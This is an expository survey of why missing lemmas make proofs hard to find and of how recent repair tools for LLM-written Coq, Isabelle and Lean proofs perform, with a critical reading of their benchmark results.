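Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, credits Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov with the first proofs that removing cuts can make a proof grow faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials. Orevkov's result gives a tower of exponentials whose height is about a quarter of d, where d measures how deeply the logical symbols are nested in the most complicated lemma. Buss raised the height to d minus a small constant, which is close to the best known upper bound.

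The philosopher George Boolos concluded from such growth that "sustained ordinary reasoning cannot be carried on" in systems without cut, because one cannot appeal to conclusions already established. His *Don't eliminate cut* (1984) compares natural deduction, which allows lemmas, with the method of trees, which breaks formulas into their parts until it finds contradictions. A passage that Heck (2022) quotes in *Explosion and Cut Required* calls the ability to use lemmas the most significant advantage of natural deduction.

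Heck notes that the essay contains a version of an argument by the logician Harvey Friedman, whose example shows the scale. It asks for a proof that a property like P reaches a tower of eight 2s:

2^2^2^2^2^2^2^2.

Friedman estimates that a proof with lemmas would take about ten pages of ordinary mathematical text, while one without them would be too long to fit in the solar system.

Sometimes a short proof requires a richer language as well as the right lemma. In another paper, *A Curious Inference*, Boolos gave an example involving a very fast-growing function. Heck reports that any standard first-order derivation of the inference, which can generalize about numbers but not about properties of numbers, would have more symbols than an exponential tower of 64 twos. A second-order derivation, which can also generalize about properties, is short enough to write down, and Jeff Ketland has formalized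 the inference in Isabelle.

### Searching without the missing lemma

A search tool that cannot introduce lemmas has to find one of these longer proofs. At a million steps a second, it could write out the 2²⁰ steps in about a second. With 60 lemmas in the chain instead of 20, just writing out the 2⁶⁰ steps would take more than 36,000 years. Faster hardware helps little, because each additional lemma doubles the number of steps.

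Tools have a good reason to avoid inventing lemmas. In a proof without cuts, every formula is built from parts of the statement being proved, which narrows the choice of what to try next. A lemma can be any statement, so allowing lemmas may make a short proof possible but gives the tool many more options to search. A hammer can avoid this larger search only if its library already contains the lemma or something close to it.

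A missing lemma can be costly even when it would be used only once. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, a tool has five options at each step, and it tries every sequence. That makes

5²⁰ ≈ 95 trillion sequences.

If someone supplies a lemma that marks the halfway point, the tool can search for two ten-step proofs separately, which takes at most

2 × 5¹⁰ ≈ 20 million sequences.

The proof is no shorter, but it is almost five million times easier to find. Real tools search less blindly than this, so the numbers only illustrate why a sketch with the right intermediate claims can help so much.

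### Ordinary theorems and trained models

The dramatic examples are artificial. Pudlak wrote in 1998 that researchers could prove lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems. In the 2022 exchange, Friedman still called finding familiar theorems with this kind of growth an open issue. A theorem may also have a different proof that avoids the lemma and isn't much longer.

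Removing the key lemma barely lengthens the proof about primes of the form 4k+3, because the proof uses the lemma only once and a writer can put the lemma's short argument directly into the main text. The difficulty for a prover that lacks the lemma is thinking of it, and worst-case theorems about proof length do not measure that difficulty.

These results also don't provide a minimum length that would help a grader detect an omission. First-order logic is undecidable, so, as Pudlak notes, no computable function of a statement's length can bound the length of its shortest proof. One can sometimes prove a minimum for a particular theorem, as in the example with P, but there is no general formula.

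The results about transformers are also worst-case results, which require a correct answer on every input and describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. A model could do well with fewer steps on the inputs people give it, or fail long before reaching a theoretical limit because training did not produce suitable weights. It might also run a program instead of writing out the calculation. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating the formal results to trained models is a central challenge for the field.

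These limits matter most for long calculations and large case checks, where a model may not have room to write every necessary step. They are a poor explanation for many of the omissions graders report. The identity behind the 4k+3 proof takes one line, so no known limit on transformers or proofs explains why a model would leave it out.

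## Experiments on repairing a model's first proof

If a model leaves out a line it had room to write, a tool might add it afterwards. Developers of many theorem-proving tools assume that a model's first proof usually has a sound plan and faulty details. Their tools keep the plan, use a proof assistant to find the errors, and try to fix them.

These tools prove many more theorems than the models do alone, largely because a hammer can often finish a goal once the model has broken the theorem into smaller parts. Changing only the model that writes the first draft changes how many theorems a tool proves, which is the clearest evidence that the draft matters. Experiments that supply or remove part of a proof generally support this too. But most of them also change the number of attempts or the amount of work left, so they don't show how much the structure itself helps.

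### From first script to repaired proof

Lu, Delaware and Zhang (2024) describe PALM, a repair tool for Coq (now called Rocq), in *Proof Automation with Large Language Models*. Before building it, they asked GPT-3.5 for one proof of each of 579 theorems from Verdi, a project that verifies distributed systems. They ran each proof in Coq, recorded the first error, and sorted the 520 errors by type.

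About half of the errors (258) were attempts to apply a theorem or hypothesis that did not match the goal. For example, Coq will not apply the hypothesis m = n directly to the goal n = m. Another 79 errors were references to things that did not exist, and 61 were attempts to rewrite a goal with an equation whose left side did not appear in it. Most of the rest were misused commands, duplicate names, or wrong bullets (the symbols that separate the cases of a proof).

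Lu and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 often found the right high-level structure but got the details wrong. For instance, it often used induction where it was appropriate but could not prove the resulting cases. The error counts alone can't confirm this conclusion, because the first error in a proof with a hopeless strategy may also be an invented name.

PALM works as follows:

1. It searches the project for relevant theorems and definitions and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes one complete proof script.
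2. Coq runs the script one tactic at a time until a tactic fails.
3. PALM uses the error message to choose a repair rule.
4. If the rule does not work, CoqHammer, a hammer for Coq, tries to prove the open goal.
5. If CoqHammer fails, PALM undoes the previous tactic and tries the hammer on the earlier goal. If it cannot prove one of the cases that a tactic created, it discards that tactic and all its cases.

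There are four repair rules. Reference replacement replaces an unknown name with similar existing names until one works. Renaming adds an apostrophe to a name already in use. Bullet transformation inserts the bullet that Coq expected. Premise augmentation gives a misused theorem to one of CoqHammer's tactics, which searches for a correct way to use it.

One of the test theorems is that a ≤ a·a for every integer a. GPT-3.5 sensibly split the proof into three cases, a = 0, a > 0 and a < 0, but then began an unnecessary induction in the positive case and could not finish it. PALM discarded the induction and gave the whole positive case to CoqHammer, which proved it with three library facts. CoqHammer also proved the negative case. The final proof kept only the model's split into cases and its one-word proof for zero.

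### What the hammer and the first script contribute

Lu and colleagues tested PALM on 10,842 theorems from CoqGym, a collection of open-source Coq projects, leaving out the Verdi project. With GPT-3.5, PALM proved 40.4% of them. An earlier method, Draft, Sketch, and Prove (DSP), proved 22.9% with the same model and hammer. In DSP, the model writes a sketch and the hammer fills the gaps, but DSP does not repair a faulty sketch.

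They also removed parts of PALM one at a time:

| Version | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 402 (3.7%) |
| PALM without backtracking | 702 (6.5%) |
| PALM without premise augmentation | 4,094 (37.8%) |
| PALM without the search for relevant theorems | 4,147 (38.2%) |
| PALM without renaming | 4,175 (38.5%) |
| PALM without bullet transformation | 4,225 (39.0%) |
| PALM without reference replacement | 4,249 (39.2%) |
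| Full PALM | 4,377 (40.4%) |

Each repair rule helped a little, but backtracking accounted for most of the gain. Removing backtracking also removed CoqHammer's attempts at open goals, so the experiment does not separate the effect of undoing bad steps from that of CoqHammer.

*Cobblestone* (Kasibatla, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that CoqHammer alone, without a script, proves 26.6% of CoqGym. Over that baseline, GPT-3.5's scripts added about 14 percentage points. Llama 3 8B proved only seven theorems alone but reached 31.7% with PALM, so its scripts added about 5 points. These estimates are rough because the two studies used different theorems and time limits.

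The comparison between models is more reliable because the rules, hammer and theorems were the same. PALM proved 944 more theorems when GPT-3.5 wrote the first script than when Llama 3 8B did. GPT-4o's scripts added another 237.

Neither PALM's rules nor CoqHammer performs induction, so PALM cannot prove a theorem that needs induction if the first script leaves it out. Lu and colleagues say that PALM struggles when the first script is completely wrong. They traced most of the failures they sampled to missing lemmas or tactics.

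### Asking the model again

PALM calls the model only once. An alternative is to show the model its failed proof and ask for another. *Baldur* (First, Rabe and colleagues, 2023) tested this with one model trained to write whole Isabelle proofs and a second trained to repair them. The repair model received the theorem, the failed proof and Isabelle's error message.

Each repair uses model time that could have gone to a fresh attempt, so First and colleagues compared the two using equal amounts of computation. With 16 fresh attempts per theorem, the system proved 34.8% of 6,336 theorems. With eight fresh attempts and one repair of each, it proved 36.3%, or about 95 more theorems. The gain depended on showing the repair model the error message, since without it repair did no better than fresh attempts using the same amount of computation.

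One failed proof shows the kind of information an error message can provide. The theorem states that if f(0) = 0 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), then applying f to a sum gives the same result as applying f to each term and then adding. The model tried induction on the set of terms without first separating finite sets from infinite ones. Isabelle returned an error message that identified the line and the problem, which was a failure to determine which induction rule to use. The human proof treats the two cases separately.

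The small gain does not show that the failed drafts had useful structure. In training, the repair model learned to answer each failed proof with the human proof of the theorem, whatever strategy the draft had used, so it could discard the draft and start again. The error messages in training also covered only the first error in each proof, which was usually near the beginning.

### Saving the parts that work

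Later tools keep checking a proof after the first error. *ProofAug* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has the model write a full proof, then replaces each failed part with a gap, leaving the most detailed outline that Isabelle will accept. Automatic provers then try to fill the gaps. If they can't fill a gap, ProofAug deletes the block around it and gives them the block's overall goal instead.

A rough sketch may leave gaps that are too hard for the provers, but a detailed one gives the model more chances to make mistakes. ProofAug tries to avoid this problem by starting with a full proof, keeping the details that work, and falling back to a rougher outline elsewhere.

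APOLLO (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) similarly repairs a model's proofs in Lean. It corrects common syntax errors, removes broken lines or blocks, and marks each unproved goal with "sorry". Lean's built-in solvers try those goals first. The model then gets up to 32 attempts to prove each remaining goal as a small, separate theorem. APOLLO repeats the process on any failed parts of those proofs.

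Both teams tested their tools on miniF2F, the benchmark of school-level competition problems:

| Tool | Model | Comparison method | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofAug | DeepSeekMath 7B | 28.7% (1 sample) | 36.5% (1 sample) |
| ProofAug | DeepSeekMath 7B | 40.6% (10 samples) | 44.7% (10 samples) |
| ProofAug | DeepSeekMath 7B | 49.2% (100 samples) | 52.5% (100 samples) |
| APOLLO | Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | 84.0% (64 samples) | 84.9% (63 samples) |
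| APOLLO | Kimina-Prover 7B | 70.8% (1,024 samples) | 75.0% (307 samples) |
| APOLLO | Goedel-Prover-SFT | 64.7% (25,600 samples) | 65.6% (362 samples) |
| APOLLO | o3-mini | 24.6% (32 samples) | 40.2% (8 samples) |

APOLLO's sample counts are averages, and many of the samples are short proofs of small goals. Its baseline is sampling whole proofs from the same model, while ProofAug's baseline is a version of DSP, which already uses automatic provers.

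ProofAug solved 19 more of the 244 problems than the simpler method with one sample, but only 8 more with 100. With more attempts, the simpler method therefore solves many of the problems whose drafts ProofAug can rescue. The comparison also has two confounds. The prompts differed because the simpler method used sketches instead of full proofs, and the sample counts leave out the provers' running time, which could reach two minutes for one goal.

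APOLLO greatly reduced the sampling some models needed, but it helped Goedel-Prover-V2, the strongest, solve only about two more problems with nearly the same amount of sampling. Ospanov and colleagues also say that APOLLO raised the accuracy of o3-mini and o4-mini from 3–7% to over 40%. The 3–7% figures are for a single attempt, and o3-mini alone reached 24.6% with 32 attempts, so repair explains only part of the increase.

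Which parts of APOLLO helped depended on the model. o4-mini, which often wrote outdated Lean syntax, had an accuracy of 7.0% without APOLLO. No single part raised this above 8.2%, but all of them together raised it to 46.7%. Kimina-Prover, which had been trained to write Lean, gained nothing from the syntax fixes. Asking it again to prove the open goals raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 69.3%, and adding the solvers raised it to 75.0%. Some of this gain probably comes from the extra samples, since Kimina-Prover reached 70.8% without APOLLO with 1,024 attempts.

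The proofs that APOLLO repaired were on average at least twice as long as those the models completed alone, so the tool was not just fixing typing errors in short proofs. But Ospanov and colleagues warn that APOLLO is less likely to succeed if the first draft omits a critical lemma or takes a wrong approach. Their experiments removing parts of the tool don't measure this effect.

### Giving a tool the right lemmas or cases

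Kasibatla and colleagues tested the value of structure more directly by giving their tool, Cobblestone, information from human proofs. Cobblestone first tries CoqHammer, then asks GPT-4 for four proofs. When a proof hits an error, Cobblestone temporarily accepts the broken part without proof and continues, to find which cases already work. It keeps those cases and repeats the process on the others, using up to 20 samples in total.

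The researchers tested Cobblestone on two random sets of 100 theorems, one from CoqGym and the other from coq-wigderson, a verification of a graph-colouring algorithm. In one version of the test, Cobblestone received the lemmas that the human proof used. In another, it also received the opening steps that split the human proof into cases.

| Information supplied | CoqGym | coq-wigderson |
|---|---|---|
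| None | 48% | 38% |
| Lemmas | 50% | 43% |
| Lemmas and the split into cases | 47% | 52% |
| Proved by at least one version | 58% | 55% |

The often-quoted figure of 58% combines all three versions, so it is not directly comparable with the unaided 48%. Three runs have more chances to succeed than one, even without new information. Three unaided runs would be a fairer baseline.

The split into cases helped much more on coq-wigderson than on CoqGym. On coq-wigderson, the version that received the split proved 16 theorems that the unaided version missed, and missed 2 that the unaided version proved. On CoqGym, the corresponding numbers were 7 and 8. GPT-4 may have seen the CoqGym proofs in training, since they were public before its training data ended, while coq-wigderson appeared afterwards. If so, it may already have known useful ways to split the CoqGym theorems. Chance could also explain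 some of the difference, because each set has only 100 theorems.

Generating new drafts of a proof can help a model as much as giving it information from a human proof. Kasibatla and colleagues ran PALM 15 times so that it used about as many tokens as Cobblestone. On CoqGym, PALM's success rate rose from 34% in one run to 52%, higher than any single version of Cobblestone. On coq-wigderson, it rose from 16% to 30%. PALM's repair procedure stayed the same, so most of the gain probably came from new first scripts, though CoqHammer's results can also vary between runs.

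### Supplying one identity

A much smaller test supplied a single missing fact. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to prove properties of spacecraft controllers. One proof, for a docking controller whose thrusters can reach their maximum force, has nine cases. The researchers removed the proofs of two cases and asked a language model to restore them, giving it a written plan and a finished proof of another case.

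The fact they supplied was an exact algebraic identity. An identity can turn an inequality into routine algebra. For example,

x² − 4x + 5 = (x − 2)² + 1

shows at once that the left side is always positive. The identity in this test was much less convenient, with whole numbers of up to 46 digits.

Without the identity, the model failed in all four attempts at one of the cases. With it, the model proved both cases on the first try, in 84 and 94 seconds. But two of the four failed attempts had already stated the identity exactly, so the model could find it without help. Jain and colleagues did not keep the prompts or Lean's messages, and they can't tell which step failed.

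The sample is also too small to rule out luck. Of the five attempts at the first case, only the one with the identity succeeded. If the identity made no difference and exactly one attempt was going to succeed, there was a 1/5 chance that it would be that one. The report gives no attempts at the second case without the identity.

In a separate test without a written plan, the openly downloadable model gpt-oss-120b proved none of 11 statements in 88 calls, with or without the identity. When it had the identity, its last attempts at eight of the nine docking cases included it in full but failed later in the proof. Three attempts without the identity cited a theorem that depends on the cases the model was trying to prove. The identity was not enough for this model, but the test does not show that a plan would have been enough, because the first experiment used a different model.

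### Removing part of a finished proof

Researchers can also remove steps from a proof and test how well a model restores them. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (Xie and Wang, 2026) does this with VCoT-Bench, a set of 1,988 tasks based on 150 verified Rust programs. An automatic solver had proved the programs correct, but its proofs were too detailed for people to follow. Xie and Wang used language models to rewrite the proofs as readable steps, checked the result with a verifier, and removed blocks of steps for ten other models to fill in.

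The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 71.6% when 10% of the blocks were missing and 17.2% when all were missing. Every model's accuracy fell steeply as the share of missing blocks rose from 10% to 40%, and much more slowly after that. Xie and Wang suggest that at around 40%, a proof loses the critical anchors a model needs to infer its logic.

There is a simpler possible explanation. Removing more blocks also gives the model more blocks to get right. Suppose a proof has ten blocks, and the model restores each one correctly with probability 0.7, however much of the proof it can see. Its chance of restoring every missing block is

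0.7 with one block missing,
0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24 with four missing, and
0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03 with all ten missing.

This also falls steeply up to 40% and slowly after that, even though seeing less of the proof has no effect on the model. The published curve therefore does not show that 40% is a special threshold.

GPT-5 mini judged whether each answer had the right meaning, and it agreed with the researchers on 92.7% of a sample. The scores are not simple success rates, because an answer with valid syntax but the wrong meaning still earned a quarter of a point. A model that gave only such answers would score 25%, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 17.2% does not show that it restored any whole proof. Small programs also raise the scores at 100%, because a program with only one block can appear only there.

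Another part of the benchmark removes about a third of the proof each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 69.0% when the first third was missing, 66.0% when the last third was missing, and 46.4% when the middle third was missing. Xie and Wang attribute the lower score for the middle third to its connecting steps, which follow how the program's state changes. This is better evidence that some parts of a proof are harder to replace than others, although the middle may also contain more assertions about particular states, which were the hardest for models throughout.

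### Single steps and whole proofs

Even a model that can do every step may fail to put a proof together. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*, tested this with equations that mix ordinary arithmetic with operations on binary digits. A simple example is

x + y = (x ⊕ y) + 2(x ∧ y),

where ⊕ adds each pair of digits without carrying and ∧ finds the places where a carry begins. The equations in the test were much more complicated, and the models had to prove them with basic algebraic laws, without the tactics that would settle them automatically.

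The researchers had a complete Lean proof of each equation, and they turned every step that changed one side of the equation into a separate small problem. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 98.88% of these problems but failed to assemble the steps into complete proofs. Even DeepSeek-Prover-V2 succeeded only 12% of the time on the full equations.

The small problems leave out much of the planning, because each one tells the model exactly what to start from and what to reach. If the model had those targets for a 20-step proof, and its successes were independent, it would complete every step with probability

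0.9888²⁰ ≈ 0.80.

The large gap between this figure and the failure on whole proofs suggests that much of the difficulty lay in choosing the intermediate expressions.

Retries may account for some of the gap as well. The study generally counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. If the 98.88% figure follows the same rule and all the steps are equally hard, a single attempt could succeed with a probability of only

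1 − 0.0112^(1/16) ≈ 0.24.

A model with that level of reliability would almost never write ten correct steps in a row, even with the right plan. An experiment could help distinguish poor planning from accumulated errors by letting the model plan its own proof and retry each step, with Lean checking the result.

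## Failure analyses of missing lemmas and wrong strategies

A proof can fail because it has a wrong detail, lacks a lemma, or follows a strategy that cannot work. A wrong detail, such as a misspelled name, needs a local correction. A missing lemma has to be found in the library or, if nobody has proved it yet, stated and proved. A wrong strategy has to be replaced, because adding lemmas will not fix it.

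Error messages from a proof assistant help most with fixing wrong details. They help much less when a lemma is missing, which is the main problem in the failures that researchers have examined most closely. Less is known about wrong strategies because none of these studies counts them separately.

### Eight proofs with the same plan

*Planning to Hammer* (June 2026), which presents a Rocq tool called Quarry, gives a clear example of missing lemmas from coq-wigderson, one of the projects used to test Cobblestone. The theorem is about a graph with maximum degree n, where the degree of a vertex is its number of neighbours. It says that if v and x are different vertices of degree n and are not neighbours, removing x leaves the maximum degree at n.

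On paper, the proof takes a few lines. Removing x cannot raise the degree of any other vertex, so the new maximum is at most n. The vertex v still has all n of its neighbours, since x was not one of them, so the new maximum is at least n. It therefore equals n.

GPT-5.2 wrote eight separate proofs of this theorem in Rocq. All eight used this plan, as the human-written proof does, and Rocq rejected them all. In Rocq, each part of the argument needs lemmas about how the project represents graphs. For example, showing that v has kept its neighbours requires facts about looking up a vertex after a removal and about the sizes of sets. The plan needs about ten auxiliary lemmas, totalling about 176 lines.

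Each draft cited between two and five lemmas that do not exist, such as "max_deg_non_increasing". Where a part of the proof was too difficult, the model marked it as admitted or left it unfinished. In seven drafts, the model also wrote ≤ without specifying natural numbers, so Rocq interpreted it as a comparison of positive integers and reported a type error. Correcting this would take only a few characters but would not supply the missing lemmas.

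These lemmas are routine facts that a mathematician would not ask to see, unlike the unsupported claims that contained most of the difficulty in the research-level proofs. According to the paper, a model cannot work out so many details coherently in one pass. Requiring the model to write a single proof script may also have contributed. Quarry, whose main experiments also used GPT-5.2, obtained suitable lemmas by asking the model for their statements first.

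### What error messages can fix

*LLM2Cert* (2026) gives an example of a wrong detail that a model fixed. This system proposes formulas that certify how a controlled system behaves, then tries to prove that they are valid. One proof in Lean had to show that, whenever x² + y² = 1,

2x²/(1 + x²) + 2y²/(1 + y²) + qxy + (2/5)(1 + cos x)y² ≥ 3/10,

where q = −7/5 + x²/5. Since x² and y² are at most 1, the first two terms are at least x² and y², which add up to 1. The third term is at least −7/10 and the last is never negative, so the total is at least 3/10. The model's first two attempts failed because of a missing lemma name and a mismatched argument. It used Lean's error messages to write a third version, which Lean accepted.

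Feedback of this kind can be more useful than extra attempts. In *What Helps Agentic Lean Provers?*, a model solved none of 100 tasks with one attempt per task and three with eight. With feedback from Lean, it solved five to eight in each of four runs.

Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, ran a similar test on undergraduate and graduate mathematics. They gave models up to three turns to correct a proof using Lean's messages, while keeping the total number of turns fixed. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 9.06% to 13.75%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 5.00% to 7.50%.

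The feedback mainly helped the models fix syntax and similar local errors. Once those were fixed, the proofs often failed because of unproved goals, misapplied theorems or mismatched types. Yuan and colleagues conclude that feedback does not reliably repair an incomplete or incorrect strategy. They base this on reading the failed proofs and do not report the number of failures of each kind.

The graph theorem shows why a repair tool can miss a lemma even when the error message is accurate. If a draft cites "max_deg_non_increasing", Rocq can report that no such lemma exists, but the message does not include a correct statement or a proof. PALM would try existing lemmas with similar names. Cobblestone would keep the parts that work and retry the goals that Rocq's tactics created. Splitting the equality into two inequalities creates two such goals, but neither states the facts about neighbours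 that the proof needs.

This is a limit of how those tools use errors. A model could respond to the same message by stating and proving the lemma, and some newer tools ask it to.

### Planning the lemmas first

Quarry asks for the lemmas before it tries to prove the theorem in full:

1. CoqHammer tries to prove the goal directly.
2. If it fails, a language model proposes up to eight plans. Each plan contains a list of lemma statements and a script that proves the goal from them.
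3. Rocq checks each script while temporarily accepting the lemmas without proof. Quarry discards plans whose scripts fail and plans in which a lemma merely repeats the goal.
4. A simple scoring model estimates how hard each lemma will be for CoqHammer, using 28 features such as the length of the goal and the number of hypotheses. Quarry chooses the plan whose hardest lemma has the lowest score.
5. Quarry applies the same process to each lemma in the chosen plan.

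The chosen plan for the graph theorem had four lemmas. CoqHammer directly proved the one stating that removing a vertex never raises the maximum degree. The other three state that a vertex keeps its degree when a non-neighbour is removed, that the maximum degree is at least the degree of any vertex, and how removing a vertex changes each remaining vertex's neighbours. Proving these three required more lemmas, and the finished proof was a tree of 12 goals.

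The third step checks that the lemmas would be enough to prove the goal, but not that they are true. Rocq accepts false lemmas at this stage, and the scoring model does not look for counterexamples. If the chosen plan contains a false lemma, Quarry cannot complete the plan and, by default, does not try the next one for that goal.

*Planning to Hammer* compared Quarry with other tools on 100 theorems from CoqGym, 100 from coq-wigderson, and 58 problems translated from Rust verification. Every tool that needed a general-purpose model used GPT-5.2, and each had ten minutes per theorem.

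| Method | CoqGym | coq-wigderson | Translated Rust problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoqHammer alone | 19% | 22% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 writing whole proofs | 45% | 31% | 2% |
| Cobblestone | 38% | 35% | 2% |
| PALM | 48% | 39% | 3% |
| Quarry with one proposed plan per goal | 38% | 35% | 7% |
| Quarry without CoqHammer | 41% | 23% | 9% |
| Quarry without ranking | 51% | 49% | 12% |
| Full Quarry | 55% | 52% | 16% |

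Quarry proved more theorems than PALM, the strongest competitor, on all three sets. Asking for lemmas first did not produce this lead by itself. With only one proposed plan per goal, Quarry did worse on CoqGym than GPT-5.2 writing whole proofs, but it did much better when it could discard invalid plans and choose among the rest. CoqHammer also made a large difference, particularly on coq-wigderson.

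Ranking the plans added three or four percentage points, but this estimate is less certain because the main results come from single runs. When the researchers ran Quarry three times with a cheaper model, its scores on each set varied by two or three points.

The ten-minute time limit affected the comparison with Cobblestone. In its developers' test with GPT-4, Cobblestone proved 48% of the CoqGym theorems, compared with 38% here. Many of its proofs needed more rounds of repair than the limit allowed. When Quarry succeeded, it usually finished within one or two minutes. On CoqGym it made an average of 7.2 model requests per theorem, compared with Cobblestone's 11.5. On coq-wigderson it made fewer requests than Cobblestone but used about 12% more tokens, because its prompts were longer.

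Most of the theorems Quarry proved needed far fewer lemmas than the graph theorem. Quarry proved 116 theorems using 200 lemmas, an average of 1.72 per theorem. CoqHammer alone had proved 41 theorems. If these are among the 116 and needed no lemmas, the other 75 needed an average of about 2.7.

### Failing to find or prove a lemma

A later repair tool, ADAPT, lets a language model decide what to do after each failed proof. *Adaptive Proof Refinement with LLM-Guided Strategy Selection* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three options: propose new lemmas, search the project for existing ones, or write the proof again. The paper uses "strategy" to mean the choice among these options, not the approach taken in the proof itself.

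An evaluation of ADAPT with GPT-4o used 1,720 theorems from the histories of Rocq projects. For each theorem, it excluded the other lemmas that the theorem's author had added in the same update, since these would not have existed when the author began the proof. About 23% of the human proofs used at least one of the excluded lemmas, so a tool sometimes had to invent them itself.

With up to three rounds of repair, ADAPT proved 651 theorems (37.85%), while the best competing tool proved 549. ADAPT proved 590 when it could not propose lemmas and 519 when it could only rewrite the proof. When it chose among its three options at random, it proved 605, so having the options contributed more to the improvement than choosing well among them. ADAPT cost an average of $0.085 per theorem, compared with $0.012 for PALM and $0.154 for Cobblestone.

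Lu and colleagues then examined 100 randomly chosen failures. They attributed 39% to choosing the wrong option, 32% to carrying out the right option badly, and 29% to errors in writing the final proof. The more detailed categories are:

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| ADAPT never searched for an existing lemma it needed | 25% |
| It never proposed new lemmas when it needed them | 14% |
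| It searched with keywords that missed the required lemma | 17% |
| It proposed only trivial lemmas or could not prove the ones it proposed | 15% |
| It had the necessary lemmas but did not use them | 9% |
| It used a tactic incorrectly or made a syntax error | 20% |

One theorem about search trees states that if a tree is in order after a right rotation, it was in order before. The human proof uses an existing lemma that two definitions of "in order" are equivalent. ADAPT wrongly chose to rewrite the proof in every round instead of searching for the lemma.

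In one example of poor execution, ADAPT had to prove that if the values in a list have certain types at level n, they also have them at every lower level. It correctly proposed the corresponding lemma for a single value but could not prove it.

The third example concerns a sequence that repeats x forever. ADAPT had retrieved the necessary lemma, which says that this sequence is x followed by the same sequence. But it used Rocq's "rewrite" tactic with this lemma where it needed "apply".

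In 71 of the 100 failures (the first four rows of the table), ADAPT did not obtain a lemma that the proof needed. The lemma already existed in 42 of these cases and had to be invented in the other 29. Missing lemmas were therefore a much more common problem in this sample than wrong tactics and syntax.

The categories do not include a wrong overall plan for the proof. Some failed drafts might also have had one, so the study does not show that wrong plans are rare. GPT-4o is also an old model. In a smaller test on 500 of the theorems, GPT-5.2 raised ADAPT's success rate only slightly, from 37.6% to 39.2%, but there is no matching breakdown of the failures with GPT-5.2.

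### Citing facts that do not exist

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) examines failures on a much larger scale. Its system searches for proofs about the seL4 kernel one step at a time. A small language model proposes many next steps, Isabelle runs them, and the system continues from the most promising results. It proved up to 77.6% of the theorems, while Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%.

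The system failed on 241 theorems in the validation set. While working on them, it tried 7.77 million steps, and Isabelle returned errors for 5.43 million. Of these errors, 60.1% came from citing facts that did not exist in that context, and 17.9% came from using tactics that did not fit the current goal.

When a model cites a fact that doesn't exist, it may have misspelled the name of a real fact, which is a wrong detail, or named a fact that nobody had proved, which is a missing lemma. The system handles misspellings by replacing the unknown name with similar ones from a list of relevant facts. It also tries combining the facts in a failed step with common tactics. Together, these methods helped it prove about 19 of 77 theorems for which the model had proposed no valid steps.

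The 60.1% figure is a share of errors, so it does not mean that nonexistent facts caused 60.1% of the failed proofs. The system tried an average of about 32,000 steps per failed theorem, and one repeated mistake can add thousands of errors to the count. The figure also has no counterpart for the theorems the system proved. If the model cited nonexistent facts just as often in successful searches, they would not explain why the other searches failed.

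Larger models had similar trouble on one seL4 theorem. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 recognized the setting but cited lemmas that did not exist. Their new proofs still failed after several rounds of feedback with Isabelle's error messages. The models often misunderstood what one of the project's specialized tactics does, which an error message may not explain.

Sledgehammer finished none of the 241 failed theorems, but this is little evidence of how well it works. The system called it as a last resort, and any theorem it finished counted as a success. For these 241 theorems, running Sledgehammer on the most promising unfinished goals, with its usual time limit, was not enough.

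The system sometimes proved theorems without the lemmas used in the human proof. One such theorem is that a certain condition still holds after the kernel handles a memory fault. The human proof is one line that cites five earlier lemmas. The system used none of them and found a 29-step proof, with four intermediate conditions generated by the model. As in the theoretical results on removing lemmas, the proof became longer, but here the increase was manageable.

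### Showing that a search has run out of options

When a proof search fails, the model may have proposed the right steps but the search didn't combine them correctly, or the model may never have proposed a necessary step. Farell and Bajaj's *Certifying Failed Lean Proof-Agent Searches with Exact Replay* gives a way to tell these cases apart.

The method saves every tactic the model proposed at each point in the search, then replays them without asking the model for more. Suppose the model proposed tactics A and B for the original goal. Lean rejects A, but B leads to a new goal, for which the model proposed C and D. If C and D both fail, the replay has no tactics left to try.

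If replay exhausts all the saved possibilities in this way, it produces a closed certificate, which establishes that no sequence of the saved tactics proves the goal within fixed limits on depth and running time. Any repair within those limits therefore has to add something new, since searching the same tactics in a different order would not help.

Farell and Bajaj tested this on 100 gaps in proofs from a public Lean project. Replay found proofs for 10 gaps and closed certificates for 74, and the other 16 reached the time limit. They then added the statements of available lemmas to the model's prompt for the 74 certified failures, which led to proofs for 16 of them. Widening the search by a comparable amount without the lemmas led to only 6. Repeating the process raised the total number of solved gaps from 10 to 39, and Lean checked every new proof.

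This is direct evidence that the lemma statements helped, because the comparison also gave the model more search. But the lemmas already existed, so the experiment tests whether a model can find and use lemmas, not whether it can invent them.

The best way to use the failed search is less clear. The method that used information about the goals left at its dead ends solved 16 cases, while a control that used only the original statement solved 12. With so few cases, chance could easily explain the difference (Farell and Bajaj report p = 0.227).

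A closed certificate shows only that the saved tactics were not enough, not why the attempt failed. The model might have needed one more tactic, a lemma, or a completely different plan.

### Recognizing a wrong strategy

The best evidence of a wrong strategy is a counterexample to a lemma it needs. In the copied proof about primes of the form 4k+1, the product of 3 and 7 is a counterexample to the required lemma. A failed attempt to prove a lemma is much weaker evidence, because the lemma may be true but hard to prove.

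The seL4 system automatically looks for counterexamples using Isabelle tools that test a goal on particular values or small models, and it abandons any goal they refute. In one successful search, the model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44% led to goals that the system had already seen, and 52% of the remaining goals had counterexamples. Many of the attempted routes were therefore impossible, although the theorem was true.

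The system found a counterexample at some point in its search for 23 of the 241 failed theorems. The researchers suspect that they lost an assumption when they extracted these theorems from the project, which made them impossible to prove. A bad step could also have turned a provable goal into a false one. A counterexample to an intermediate goal shows that the route is wrong, but not that the theorem is false.

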